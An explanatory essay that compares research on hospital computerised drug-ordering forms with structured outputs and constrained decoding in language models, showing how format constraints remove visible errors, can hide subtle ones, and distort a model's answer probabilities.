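# Constrained output formats in AI oversight: errors removed and errors introduced

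## Computerised ordering in hospitals and structured outputs from AI

Computerised provider order entry (CPOE) is hospital software that clinicians use to order drugs and tests on screen instead of on paper. Structured output is an AI model's answer given as named fields with set types, such as a date, a number or a choice from a fixed list, instead of as free prose. Both replace open text with a form, and people adopted both largely because forms are easier to check than prose. Hospitals made the change first, and researchers have spent more than two decades recording which errors it removed and which it introduced there.

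### What the screen replaced

When hospitals ordered drugs on paper, a doctor wrote the drug, dose, route and frequency on a chart, someone in the pharmacy read the handwriting, a pharmacist dispensed the drug, and a nurse gave it to the patient. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer on the US government's patient-safety website, lists poor handwriting, ambiguous abbreviations and lack of knowledge among the causes of error in the early steps. Kaushal and Bates (2001), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)*, cite a study of adult inpatients that traced 56% of preventable drug injuries to ordering and 6% to transcription.

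The simplest CPOE system accepts only typed orders in a complete, standard format. A doctor who forgets to specify a route for amoxicillin cannot send the order. Nobody has to decipher a signature or wonder whether "5.0 mg" means 50 mg.

Most systems also offer drop-down lists of the available drugs, doses and routes. Default values fill a field in advance and stand unless the doctor changes them. Prewritten orders, or templates, set out a whole prescription for the doctor to accept or edit. Alerts warn about allergies and harmful drug interactions, although clinicians who see too many start to ignore even the critical ones.

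The sociologist Ross Koppel argued in a commentary, *What do we know about medication errors made via a CPOE system* (2005), that the line between layout, such as lists, and advice, such as alerts, is blurry, because a menu of doses influences which dose a doctor orders, whether or not the designers thought of it as advice.

In 2005 only 5% to 9% of US hospitals had computerised provider order entry (CPOE). Use grew quickly after a 2009 federal law promoted digital records, and according to PSNet most hospitals and outpatient practices now have some form of it.

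### The Koppel study and its critics

Most early research on computerised physician order entry (CPOE) examined how many errors it prevented. In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (JAMA, 2005), Koppel, Metlay and colleagues examined which errors it made more likely.

Between 2002 and 2004 the team was studying stress and prescribing mistakes at a 750-bed teaching hospital. The ordering system kept coming up in open-ended interviews, so they investigated it too. They held 32 one-on-one interviews and five focus groups, followed doctors and nurses at work, watched pharmacists review orders, and surveyed 261 house staff (doctors in training), 88% of those eligible. They identified 22 types of error risk. Ten came from scattered information, and twelve from a poor fit between the software's rules and the way people in the hospital worked.

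Many of the 22 risks have little to do with forms. The system crashed two or three times a week, for example, and doctors sometimes entered orders at a terminal where a colleague was still logged in. But several of the risks result directly from the format.

The dose display is the clearest example of how computerised ordering introduced errors. The screen listed each drug in the units that the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked 10 mg units, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors ordered 10 mg as the usual or minimum dose. In the survey, 73% of house staff said they had used the display in the previous three months to work out a low dose for a drug they seldom prescribed. The resulting order was legible and complete, but the dose could be too small to work.

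Splitting one decision across two forms also caused trouble. Ordering a drug and cancelling one were separate processes, so a doctor who meant to change a dose could leave the old order active, and the patient would get both doses. Spotting the duplicate might require looking through 20 screens.

About 92% of house staff reported that the ordering screens were inflexible, which made it hard to specify some drugs or to order drugs that were not on the hospital's approved list. Staff entered unlisted drugs in a separate section of the screen. In one case, an order entered there for a drug to prevent organ rejection never reached the pharmacy, and six days passed before anyone dealt with it.

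House staff reported the error risks often, but less often than the abstract implies. The team wrote there that three quarters of house staff had observed each of the risks, and that this indicated a frequency of weekly or more. The questionnaire covered only ten of the 22 risks. In the published table, which has eight items, the share of staff reporting a problem at least once in three months ranges from 51% to 92%, with an average of roughly three quarters. The share reporting one at least a few times a week ranges from 22% to 55%.

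The study annoyed many people in medical computing. The most substantial reply came from David Bates, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston whose own research had found large reductions in error with CPOE. In *Computerized physician order entry and medication errors*, Bates (2005) objected that the team had measured perceptions of errors and had not counted actual errors or those the software prevented. The study therefore could not show whether the error rate had gone up or down.

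His other complaint was the software's age. Chin (2005) reported in *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* that the system dated from the late 1960s, that its vendor had stopped selling it in the late 1990s, and that the hospital moved to a successor in 2004. Dr Clancy of AHRQ, the federal agency that funded the research, also cautioned that the study covered only one hospital and one product.

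Koppel agreed that many newer systems did not have problems at the level he had found, but told Chin that they had surely introduced new kinds of error. He also pointed out, in California Healthline's *CPOE Study Draws Strong Reaction From Medical, IT Community*, that the hospital's system had been updated only months before the study began. Koppel and colleagues had already conceded in the JAMA paper that, without a direct comparison, they could not weigh the merits of paper ordering against those of computerised ordering.

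The critics are right about error rates. The study did not count errors, so it does not show that CPOE makes hospitals more dangerous overall, and the hospitals that did count them are a separate body of evidence. The study's account of how CPOE causes errors holds up much better, partly because the critics' own experience supports it. Kaushal and Bates describe how the layout of the potassium chloride ordering screen at Brigham and Women's at first increased dangerous orders, which staff had to intercept until the hospital found the flaw and fixed it. Bates also made the best case for forms, which is that software, unlike paper, can refuse a prescription until all the key fields have something in them.

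### Tokens, fields and schemas

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. Without format constraints, this produces prose, which suits a human reader but is awkward for a program that has to decide, say, which department gets a complaint.

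Developers ask AI models for JSON, a plain-text format for data, written as pairs of names and values inside braces. They also write a schema, a machine-readable description of which fields an output must have and which values each may take. A closed-list field, which programmers call an enum, must take its value from a fixed set of options, like a drop-down list.

Suppose a customer writes to a software company: "You charged me twice for March, please send one payment back. Also I've been locked out since Tuesday and I need my invoices by tomorrow." The company's schema has four fields. The category must be billing, technical or account. The urgency must be low, medium or high. The refund field must be true or false. The order number may be text or null, and null here is an escape value, an allowed way of leaving the field unanswered. The model returns:

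```json
{
  "category": "billing",
  "urgency": "low",
  "refund_requested": true,
  "order_number": null
}
```

Every field is present and every value is allowed, so a program can send this output to the billing team without anybody reading the original message. But the summary is bad. "Low" is wrong because the customer has a deadline tomorrow, and the lockout is missing because the customer had two problems and the category field holds only one value.

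Developers can get an answer into this format in four ways. They can describe the format in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. They can train the model to produce the format more reliably, which requires access to the model's weights and the equipment to train it, as Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) note of reinforcement-learning methods in *When Correct Isn't Usable*. They can use constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would break the schema. Or they can check the finished answer with a program and, if it fails, return it to the model with the error message for another try.

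Developers often combine prompting, checking and retrying. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested this combination on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, using a fairly strict schema with length limits and rules for the format of identifiers. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed the check. Constrained decoding would have prevented many of these failures, but Verma points out that a JSON schema can't express some rules, such as one requiring two fields to agree, so it is still useful to check the output afterwards, whichever method a developer uses.

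The AI companies now offer schema enforcement as a standard feature. In its developer guide *Structured outputs*, Anthropic promises valid syntax, correct types and no missing required fields, with a few exceptions such as refusals and answers that hit a length limit. OpenAI makes a similar promise, and adds that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes".

### Visible errors and subtle errors

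Oversight here means that people or software check an AI system's outputs and can correct or stop them. How well this works depends heavily on whether errors are visible.

A visible error, such as a missing field, broken syntax or an illegible dose, can be spotted without knowing anything about the patient or the customer. A subtle error looks complete and passes the format check, so a reviewer can find it only by comparing the output with the facts or with what somebody intended. "Urgency: low" and the 10 mg order for a patient who needs 20 mg are both subtle errors. Koppel's commentary describes a more alarming case from a British intensive care unit, where a drop-down menu led to a correctly formatted prescription for 7 mg/kg of diamorphine (medical heroin) instead of 7 mg.

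Forms clearly reduce visible errors, but it is uncertain whether they remove those errors or convert some of them into errors that are harder to see. Conversion would make things worse even if the total number of errors stayed the same, because people tend to fix the errors they can see. A pharmacist who cannot read a dose phones the doctor, but may have no reason to call about a dose that is legible and wrong.

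Constrained output formats seem both to remove and to introduce errors in language models' outputs. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small models on 14 tasks with and without constrained decoding. The constraint raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from between 78.6% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for every model. Some of this improvement came from correcting real errors. Two models had been writing prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and under the constraint they produced the correct numbers.

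Another task required a web search and an email. With one of the constrained decoders, a one-billion-parameter model produced both in valid form and got full marks from a scoring rule that checked whether the required parts were present, although the body of the email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The example shows that such an output can pass, but it is weak evidence of how often a current system would produce one, because these models are very small and far weaker than the leading ones.

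### Where the comparison is weak

A person fills in a CPOE form and other people act on it, whereas a model fills in a structured output and a person or a program reads it. The comparison therefore fails in several ways.

Many of the problems Koppel and colleagues found arise because small fonts, similar names on neighbouring lines and interruptions at a busy workstation strain human eyesight and attention. A model producing structured output doesn't read a screen or move a cursor, so the claim that it will also choose wrongly from lists needs a different explanation and has to be tested. Blocking tokens also changes the probabilities a model uses to generate the rest of its answer, a problem with no close equivalent in a doctor's use of a menu.

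The findings about displays also apply to AI oversight, where the reviewer is the person most likely to struggle with scattered information. In the hospital, the doctor placing the order had this problem because the information was scattered over 20 screens.

A doctor also knows things that are not on the form and can work around it. Staff at the hospital phoned each other to clarify orders and recorded some drugs, especially insulin, on separate sheets of paper. These workarounds caused confusion, but they also conveyed information that the software had no place for. A program that reads only the model's fields receives only what the schema has room for, and if the schema has no escape value, such as "unknown", the model cannot leave a field unanswered without breaking the format.

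Pharmacists at the hospital reviewed every order and rejected about 4% of them, whereas an AI system's output may go straight into the next program without review.

The effects of a constrained format are easier to measure in AI than in hospitals. A developer can run the same thousand support tickets through the same model with and without the schema and compare the answers line by line, which no hospital could do with its doctors. The evidence from hospitals is therefore most useful for suggesting which errors to look for and how to count them. Its percentages should not be used to estimate how often a model will make errors.

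## What hospitals measured when ordering moved from paper to screen

Koppel's team asked doctors and nurses what went wrong with computerised orders. Counting the errors takes longer, because someone has to read every order and compare it with what the patient needed, first on paper charts and then on the new system. Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues (2012) did this at two teaching hospitals in Sydney for *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*.

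### The count in Sydney

Three pharmacists from outside the hospitals reviewed the medication charts for 3,291 admissions on six wards. A geriatric ward at Hospital A and a psychiatry ward and a cardiology ward at Hospital B switched to electronic prescribing partway through the study. Three other wards at Hospital A stayed on paper as controls, to show whether prescribing was changing even without the switch. Hospital B had no control wards. The hospitals had bought different commercial products, both with fairly limited alerts and other decision support.

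The pharmacists separated procedural errors, which are faults in how a doctor writes an order, from clinical errors, which are faults in what the order asks for. An order with a procedural error may be incomplete or unclear, or may not meet legal requirements. Clinical errors include ordering the wrong drug or the wrong dose, or duplicating a drug the patient is already taking.

On the wards with the new software, Westbrook and colleagues also looked for "system-related" errors. An error counted only if the software's design or functions had contributed to it and there was little chance of another cause, such as a doctor not knowing the drug. One example is an order for an unsuitable drug that appears next to the likely choice in a menu.

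Procedural errors almost disappeared, falling by 90% at Hospital A and 94% at Hospital B. Clinical errors rose from 1.02 to 1.39 per admission across the three wards, although the rise was statistically significant only in the smallest ward. Adding up the published counts for those wards gives these rates:

| Errors per admission | On paper | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 3.03 | 0.25 |
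| Clinical, technology-related | none possible | 0.56 |
| Clinical, all others | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Total | 4.05 | 1.64 |
| Clinical errors as a share of the total | 25% | 85% |

Treating procedural errors as visible and clinical errors as subtle is an interpretation of the data from Westbrook and colleagues, who do not use those terms. The categories match only roughly. A duplicate order, for example, is a clinical error, but a careful reader of the whole chart could spot it.

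On this interpretation, doctors' errors fell from about four per admission to fewer than two, and changed from mostly visible to mostly subtle.

### Why the share is misleading

If the software had removed the same procedural errors and left clinical errors at 1.02 per admission, the clinical share of errors would still have risen from 25% to 80%. The actual rise to 85% therefore doesn't prove that the software turned visible errors into subtle ones.

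The same thing happened at a children's hospital in Zurich, where Satir, Pfiffner and colleagues (2023), in *Prescribing errors in children*, compared 500 patients from before CPOE with 500 from after it. Errors fell from 78.4 to 25.1 per 100 prescriptions, mainly because far fewer prescriptions lacked necessary information. The average error became more severe, and the share that could have harmed a child rose from 24% to 42%. Yet the number of potentially harmful errors fell from 18.4 to 10.5 per 100 prescriptions. The children were safer, even though the average error was worse. (The severity ratings are shaky, since the two raters agreed only slightly on them.)

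Dosing errors in Zurich barely changed, at 5.6 per 100 prescriptions before and 5.2 after. The new system had no automatic dose check.

The count of technology-related errors in Sydney is better evidence that computerised ordering traded some errors for others, because it is based on what caused them. The pharmacists attributed 358 of the 1,029 errors on the computerised wards to the software, and 353 of those were clinical. Without those 353, clinical errors would have fallen significantly, from 1.02 to 0.83 per admission.

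That subtraction assumes that a doctor who made a mistake on the screen would have written a correct order by hand, which won't always be true. The software may also have contributed little to the fall to 0.83, because clinical errors also fell by about a fifth on the control wards, which had no new software.

On the other hand, the pharmacists may have counted too few technology-related errors. Their count of 358 excludes 120 timing errors at Hospital B. Timing errors there rose from 0.03 to 0.26 per admission, and the team thought the software's default times were probably responsible.

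The most convincing evidence comes from error rates, which don't depend on anyone's judgement about causes. Orders for the wrong strength, meaning the amount of drug in each tablet or vial, fell from 0.27 to 0.04 per admission at Hospital A and rose from 0.06 to 0.24 at Hospital B. Orders for the wrong route rose from 0.11 to 0.17 at Hospital A and fell from 0.10 to 0.06 at Hospital B. The route figures rest on small numbers, but the strength figures are hard to explain without the software, because a general change in how Sydney's doctors prescribed would have moved both hospitals' rates in the same direction.

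Electronic ordering was a net benefit on these wards, removing about five procedural errors for every technology-related error it introduced. Serious errors, those likely to cause at least a longer stay or lasting loss of function, fell by 44%, from 0.25 to 0.14 per admission. They fell by 17% on the control wards, which was not statistically significant. Only 11 of the 358 technology-related errors were serious.

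About two thirds of the drop in serious errors came from procedural ones, which fell from 81 to 3. Incomplete and unclear orders had themselves been dangerous, so removing visible errors helped a good deal even where clinical errors did not fall.

### Do the new errors wear off?

The Sydney pharmacists collected their second round of data between 10 and 28 weeks after each ward switched. Perhaps the doctors were still learning the software, and the new errors would have faded with practice.

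Ten years later, a trial at an Australian children's hospital tested the early effects more rigorously (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*). Wards switched to the electronic system one after another in random order, so each served as its own comparison. In the first 70 days, procedural errors fell by 35% and the overall clinical error rate hardly changed, but potentially harmful errors rose by 62%.

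A year after the switch, clinical errors were 36% below their level on paper, and potentially harmful ones had returned to about their original level. This later comparison was not randomised, so something else at the hospital may have contributed to the improvement.

Duplicate orders were still 48% more common than on paper. The study's pharmacists thought doctors were typing a new order to correct an old one and forgetting to stop the old one, the same slip Koppel's team had described.

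The 2022 trial also has unusually direct evidence on oversight, because the reviewers recorded any sign in the patient's notes that staff had noticed a clinical error. Staff had noticed 9.3% of these errors when ordering was on paper, 15.4% in the first 70 days on screen, and 17.3% a year later.

The share of errors that staff appeared to notice went up with electronic ordering. It should have gone down if errors in tidy electronic orders were harder to catch, although electronic records may also preserve more traces of corrections than paper does. For more than 80% of the clinical errors in both formats, there was no sign that staff had noticed them, which is a poor record for human review.

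Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, followed the same hospital for longer. They took 35,322 orders from three periods and examined the 1,315 errors that reviewers had rated as capable of causing at least moderate harm. Two pharmacists independently judged whether the software had contributed to each error, entering orders in a test copy of the system to see how it could have happened. They attributed 428 of the errors to the software.

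After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate of technology-related errors was 1.49 per 100 orders immediately after the switch, 0.87 a year later and 1.11 after four years. The fall in the first year was statistically significant. Errors persisted after four years, at a rate not significantly different from the starting rate. However, the data are compatible with anything from a 41% fall to an 8% rise over the four years, so they do not rule out an improvement.

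Technology-related errors made up 31% of potentially harmful errors at the start, 26% after a year and 43% after four years. Their rate was lower after four years than at the start, but their share was higher because other potentially harmful errors had fallen more sharply, from 3.2 to 1.5 per 100 orders.

Across the three periods, the software contributed to 119 of the 185 errors in the top two categories of potential harm. This is much more worrying than the result on the adult wards, where 11 of 358 cases were serious. Children's doses often depend on weight, which may make it easier for a small slip on the screen to become a large overdose, but the studies did not test this explanation.

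Raban and colleagues also checked how many of the errors the software could have stopped. Five years after the switch, pharmacists entered all 428 faulty orders into the version of the system then in use. Its decision support should have prevented 140 of them, about a third, if doctors used it as intended. Most of that support was gentle guidance, such as prewritten orders with the usual dose filled in. Only 10 of the 428 orders triggered a hard stop, where the software refuses to continue.

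A hard stop is the closest thing in a hospital to a schema that rejects an AI model's output. The sample excluded any order the system had already blocked, so the low figure of ten out of 428 doesn't mean that hard stops are useless. Most of the errors left in the sample broke no existing rule.

The team suggested two reasons the errors lasted. New junior doctors arrive every year and have to learn the system's quirks, and the managers who maintain it rely on users' requests and incident reports, which give little idea of how often each kind of error occurs.

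### The dispute over deaths

In 2005, the year of Koppel's study, a children's hospital in Pittsburgh reported a higher death rate after it introduced CPOE. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) looked at 1,942 children referred by other hospitals for specialist care. In the 13 months before CPOE, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.6%). After the team adjusted for other influences on mortality, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with CPOE (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

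A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It is much less clear that the ordering software caused it, because the hospital changed so much else at the same time. It installed the system throughout the building in six days. A published reply, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006), listed the other changes. Staff could no longer send orders until a child had arrived and been registered. Drugs came from a central pharmacy instead of a nearby one, and doctors and nurses worked further apart while writing orders.

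Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, add that doctors were spending more time entering orders and less time caring for patients.

These explanations mostly involve delay, which can kill a critically ill child even if every order is correct. None of them requires a doctor to have picked the wrong item from a list or filled in a field incorrectly. The study is therefore weak evidence about formats, and stronger evidence about the danger of changing a whole way of working in a week. An AI developer who introduced a schema and removed a human review step in the same release would also struggle to tell which change caused the harm.

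A second children's hospital then installed the same software. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths in the hospital's intensive care unit over the following 13 months.

Before the installation, however, the hospital's leaders had discussed the problems with their counterparts in Pittsburgh. They prepared standard order sets so doctors could work faster, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the system, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face.

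The second hospital's result makes it hard to argue that the software raises mortality wherever it is installed. But it doesn't show what caused the rise in deaths in Pittsburgh, because the second hospital had removed the suspected causes in advance. We would expect the same result there whether Pittsburgh's rushed installation had killed patients or the rise in deaths had nothing to do with CPOE.

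Later evidence on deaths is mildly reassuring. Bogale, Derseh and colleagues (2024) pooled 42 studies in *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* and found that the odds of death were about 6% lower with electronic records. Of the 54 studies in their wider review, only two reported a significant increase in deaths, one of them the Pittsburgh study. But the review covers electronic records of all kinds, including systems that warn doctors about patients who are getting worse, so it can't isolate the effect of order forms.

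### The balance across many hospitals

The newest meta-analysis of CPOE and decision support, *Effectiveness of enhanced computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support system* (Ong, Wahab and colleagues, 2026), found a clear benefit. It combined 12 studies of children and two of older patients. The odds of a medication error were 2.97 times as high before the change as after it for children, and 2.45 times as high for older patients.

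The children's estimate has a confidence interval of 2.81 to 3.14, which is surprisingly narrow given how much the 12 studies disagree. The direction of the effect is easier to trust than its exact size, since ten of the 12 found a significant reduction.

A drop in total errors could mostly reflect fewer illegible orders. An older meta-analysis by Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2014), *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, compared CPOE with paper in adult hospital care and excluded illegible and incomplete orders wherever the original studies reported them separately. The remaining medication errors still fell by 54%, and injuries from such errors fell by 53% in the six studies that counted them. Neither number should have fallen if forms only converted visible errors into subtle ones.

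In four of the 16 studies that Nuckols and colleagues pooled for medication errors, the software gave doctors a form but no decision support, meaning no advice on what to order. Errors fell by about half there too, which suggests that the form itself improves what doctors order as well as how it looks on the page. But four studies are not many, and 13 of the 16 only compared a hospital before and after the change, so they don't show what would have happened without it.

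Randomised trials would be more convincing, but few compare paper with a screen. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* (Colin, Octaviany and colleagues, 2025) found 15% fewer medication errors across nine trials, most of which tested decision support.

Nuckols and colleagues' figure also makes the evidence on actual injuries look more settled than it is. *How effective electronic medication systems in reducing medication error rates* (Gates, Hardie and colleagues, 2021) pooled five studies of harm and found a risk ratio of 1.22, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 8.38. That range runs from an 82% reduction to more than eight times the risk, so the result doesn't show whether electronic systems reduce harm or increase it. In the 2022 children's trial, errors that led to actual harm occurred at similar rates on paper and in the first 70 days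 on screen, about 1.5 per 1,000 orders.

There are exceptions to the favourable average. *Hybrid electronic record* (2024) found more errors in electronic prescriptions than in handwritten ones at four South African hospitals. Errors in the drug's strength affected 18% of the electronic prescriptions and 1% of the handwritten ones.

Error counts can also move in the opposite direction from harm. In two of the studies that Nuckols and colleagues pooled, medication errors rose after hospitals adopted CPOE, while preventable injuries fell. The new errors may have been mostly low-risk ones, such as duplicate orders, or the software may have made existing errors easier to find. A hospital that tracked only total errors would have wrongly concluded that its patients were worse off.

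## How constrained decoding changes a model's answer

Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema, also changes the probabilities of the answers that remain, sometimes by a lot.

### How the blocking works

The software first translates the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid text, or into a state machine, which tracks how far the output has progressed and what may come next. If an urgency field allows only low, medium and high, the only valid next tokens once the model opens that field are those that begin one of those three words.

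Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, a comparison of constrained-decoding programs, set out the procedure as a loop:

1. The software updates its position in the format, using the text written so far.
2. It works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output.
3. The model computes its usual probabilities for every token in its vocabulary.
4. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
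5. It picks a token, adds it to the output and starts again, until the token it picks is the end marker.

When only one continuation is possible, as with a field name required by the schema, some programs insert the text directly. This helps explain Geng and colleagues' finding that constrained decoding can be about 50% faster than free generation.

The rescaling in the fourth step is a single division. Let P(t) be the model's probability for token t, given the prompt and the text so far, and let Z be the total probability of all the allowed tokens. Then:

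```
new P(t) = P(t) / Z    if the schema allows t
new P(t) = 0           if it does not
```

The discarded probability is 1 − Z, the share of the model's probability on blocked tokens. If the allowed tokens have 98% of the probability, the software discards 2%, and rescaling barely changes the probabilities of the allowed tokens. If they have 10%, it discards 90%, and every allowed token becomes ten times as likely.

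### How doubt disappears

Suppose a model has to classify the sentiment of a product review that reads, in full, "Arrived Tuesday." It gives a probability of 0.90 to "cannot tell" and splits the rest among three other answers. The developer's closed-list field allows only those three. Treating each answer as one token, Z is 0.10:

| Answer | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| cannot tell | 0.90 | 0 |
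| positive | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| negative | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| mixed | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The downstream program will usually receive "positive". It would receive the same mixture of answers for a review where the model had assigned 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three options from the start, leaving no probability for any other answer. Neither the output nor the rescaled probabilities show which case occurred.

Without the constraint, the model would have answered "cannot tell" nine times out of ten, and a person could have looked at the review. The constraint blocks that response, so the model gives an allowed answer that looks like any other. Adding "cannot tell" to the list of allowed answers would fix the problem completely in this example.

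However, discarded probability can reflect formatting as well as doubt. Models often wrap JSON in a code fence, the row of backticks that marks a block of code. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, point out that a strict schema blocks every output that starts this way. The discarded probability at the first token may then be very high, even though the constraint has removed only the code fence. Anyone using discarded probability as a warning signal therefore has to check which tokens the software blocked, and in which field.

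### Committing to an answer too early

Blocking can also distort answers that are several tokens long. Suppose an urgency field allows two values, "not urgent" and "needed today". For one message, the model gives "not" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, mostly because it is likely to continue with "stated". The probability of "urgent" after "not" is 0.01. The model gives the other 0.4 to "needed", and the probability of "today" after "needed" is 0.9.

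Writing freely, the model would produce "not urgent" 0.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.01) and "needed today" 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9). The rest of its outputs would be invalid. So "not urgent" would make up about 1.6% of the valid outputs (0.006 / 0.366).

With step-by-step blocking, "not urgent" comes out 60% of the time. Both "not" and "needed" can begin a valid answer, so the software discards nothing at the first step and picks "not" 60% of the time. Only "urgent" can follow "not", so its probability rises from 1% to 100%. If a developer sets the software to always pick the most probable token, a common way to get consistent answers, the output will be "not urgent" every time.

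In general, blocking divides the probability of each complete answer by the product of the Z values along its path. "Not urgent" gets 0.006 / (1 × 0.01) = 0.6, and "needed today" gets 0.36 / (1 × 0.9) = 0.4. To keep the model's proportions, the software would have to divide both by the same number, 0.366. Step-by-step blocking gives the biggest boost to the answers the model was least likely to finish.

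Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the effect in a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral, an open-weight model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. Then they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 or any five-digit string starting with 1. The share of outputs ending in 1 fell to 30%, because the grammar forced any output that began with 0 to be 00000.

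*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) had already reported a different form of the problem. Models returned empty strings, which the grammar allowed, and the paper suggests that the grammar's structure was unnatural for models trained on ordinary language. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends Park and colleagues' analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having the main model check a proposed run of tokens.

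The distortion is negligible if Z stays close to 1 at every step. A strong model with the schema in its prompt will probably put nearly all its probability on valid punctuation and field names, which keeps Z close to 1 for those tokens. The distortion is more likely to be serious inside a field whose list of allowed values lacks the answer the model favours. Most of the measurements come from fairly small models writing formal code, so they are a poor guide to how often a leading model would go wrong when filling in a support ticket.

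### Restoring the model's own proportions

Park and colleagues proposed weighting each token by its "expected future grammaticality", the chance that the model would produce a valid output if it wrote freely from that point. In the urgency example, the weight is 0.01 for "not" and 0.9 for "needed". Multiplying each token's probability by its weight and rescaling gives the correct probabilities, 1.6% and 98.4%. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that this weighting exactly reproduces the model's distribution over valid outputs.

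Computing the weights exactly requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, which is infeasible for real outputs, so Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates the weights. It starts as ordinary blocking, giving every allowed token a weight of 1. After each output, it lowers the weights using the probability discarded along that path. One output of "not urgent" would be enough for ASAp to find the 0.01, and the next draw would produce "not urgent" only about 1.5% of the time.

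ASAp takes far longer to converge on real tasks. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs for each of a set of tasks, most of them small programming puzzles. On one puzzle, ASAp found the correct program 1,588 times and ordinary blocking found it 12 times. On another, ASAp had still not converged, and it found the correct program 69 times while ordinary blocking found it 363 times.

There is a much simpler way to get the right proportions, which is to let the model write freely and throw away every invalid output. The trouble is the waste. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked an eight-billion-parameter model for test files in a strict format, and only 2 of 500 free outputs were valid. (On the same task, 100 draws with ASAp were further from the model's own distribution than ordinary blocking was.)

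Later methods trade accuracy against speed in different ways. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a constrained output and repeatedly rewrite part of it, using the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep each change. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, still throw away invalid outputs, but their program records every dead end it reaches so that later attempts avoid it. Valid outputs appear in exactly the proportions the model gives them, though on the software-testing tasks the program was still rejecting 70% to 95% of attempts after 100 samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) compromises by backing up part of the way after an error. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model itself while the constraint is in force.

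SHIM, introduced in *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), may be the most practical of these repairs. It adds a small model that predicts the chance of a valid ending from the position in the grammar, which the blocking software already tracks. The small model learns from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, and fitting it takes at most five minutes. On 14 formal grammars, SHIM's best versions were on average four to five times closer to the original model's own distribution than ordinary blocking was, and they took at most 1.25 times as long. Results on four database queries were more mixed, and ordinary blocking was still the best method for one of them.

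None of these methods would help with the "Arrived Tuesday" review. When each answer is one token, ordinary blocking already gives the model's exact proportions among the allowed answers, which are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A better sampling method can only match the model's proportions among answers the schema allows, and this schema doesn't allow "cannot tell". For a developer with short closed lists, adding such an escape value would probably help more than any of these algorithms.

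### When blocking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues defend constrained decoding with a theorem that blocking disallowed tokens cannot make the correct answer less likely, provided that the schema allows that answer and the prompt and the model's reasoning stay fixed.

The proof uses the division rule above. Blocking divides the probability of the correct answer by the product of the Z values along its path. Each Z is greater than 0 and at most 1, so the result is at least as large as the original probability, and larger if the software discards any probability along that path. In the review example, if "positive" is the correct label, its probability rises from 6% to 60%.

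In most of their tests, Nguyen and colleagues used software that always takes the most probable token. With this setting, blocking other tokens changes nothing if the correct answer's tokens were already the most probable at every step and the schema allows them.

The mathematics is right, and it shows that blocking by itself need not damage a model's final answer. But the result holds only under conditions that exclude much of what happens when a developer adopts a schema. Experiments are needed to determine whether accuracy falls in practice.

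The most important condition is that the schema allows the correct answer. If the correct answer to the review is "cannot tell", blocking that answer reduces its probability from 90% to zero. The wording of the allowed answers can also affect accuracy. In a small test, Nguyen and colleagues told models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked those two words and allowed only alternatives such as "Favorable" and "Bad". The accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 94.6% to 85.8%, although it could still express the right verdict.

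The code fence is a borderline case. Nguyen and colleagues count fenced JSON as wrong because their prompt asked for bare JSON, so by their definition blocking the fence removes no correct answers. A developer whose program strips the fence would count the same answer as correct, so the theorem's condition would not hold for that developer.

Fixed reasoning is also a strong condition, because many schemas include a field for the model's reasons, and the constraint can then change the reasoning before the model gets to the answer. Nguyen and colleagues accept that in that case the effect on accuracy is indeterminate in general. OpenAI's software produces fields in the order the schema lists them, so if the answer field comes first, the model fills it in before writing any reasons. A developer who adds a schema will usually also rewrite the prompt to describe it, which breaks the remaining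 condition.

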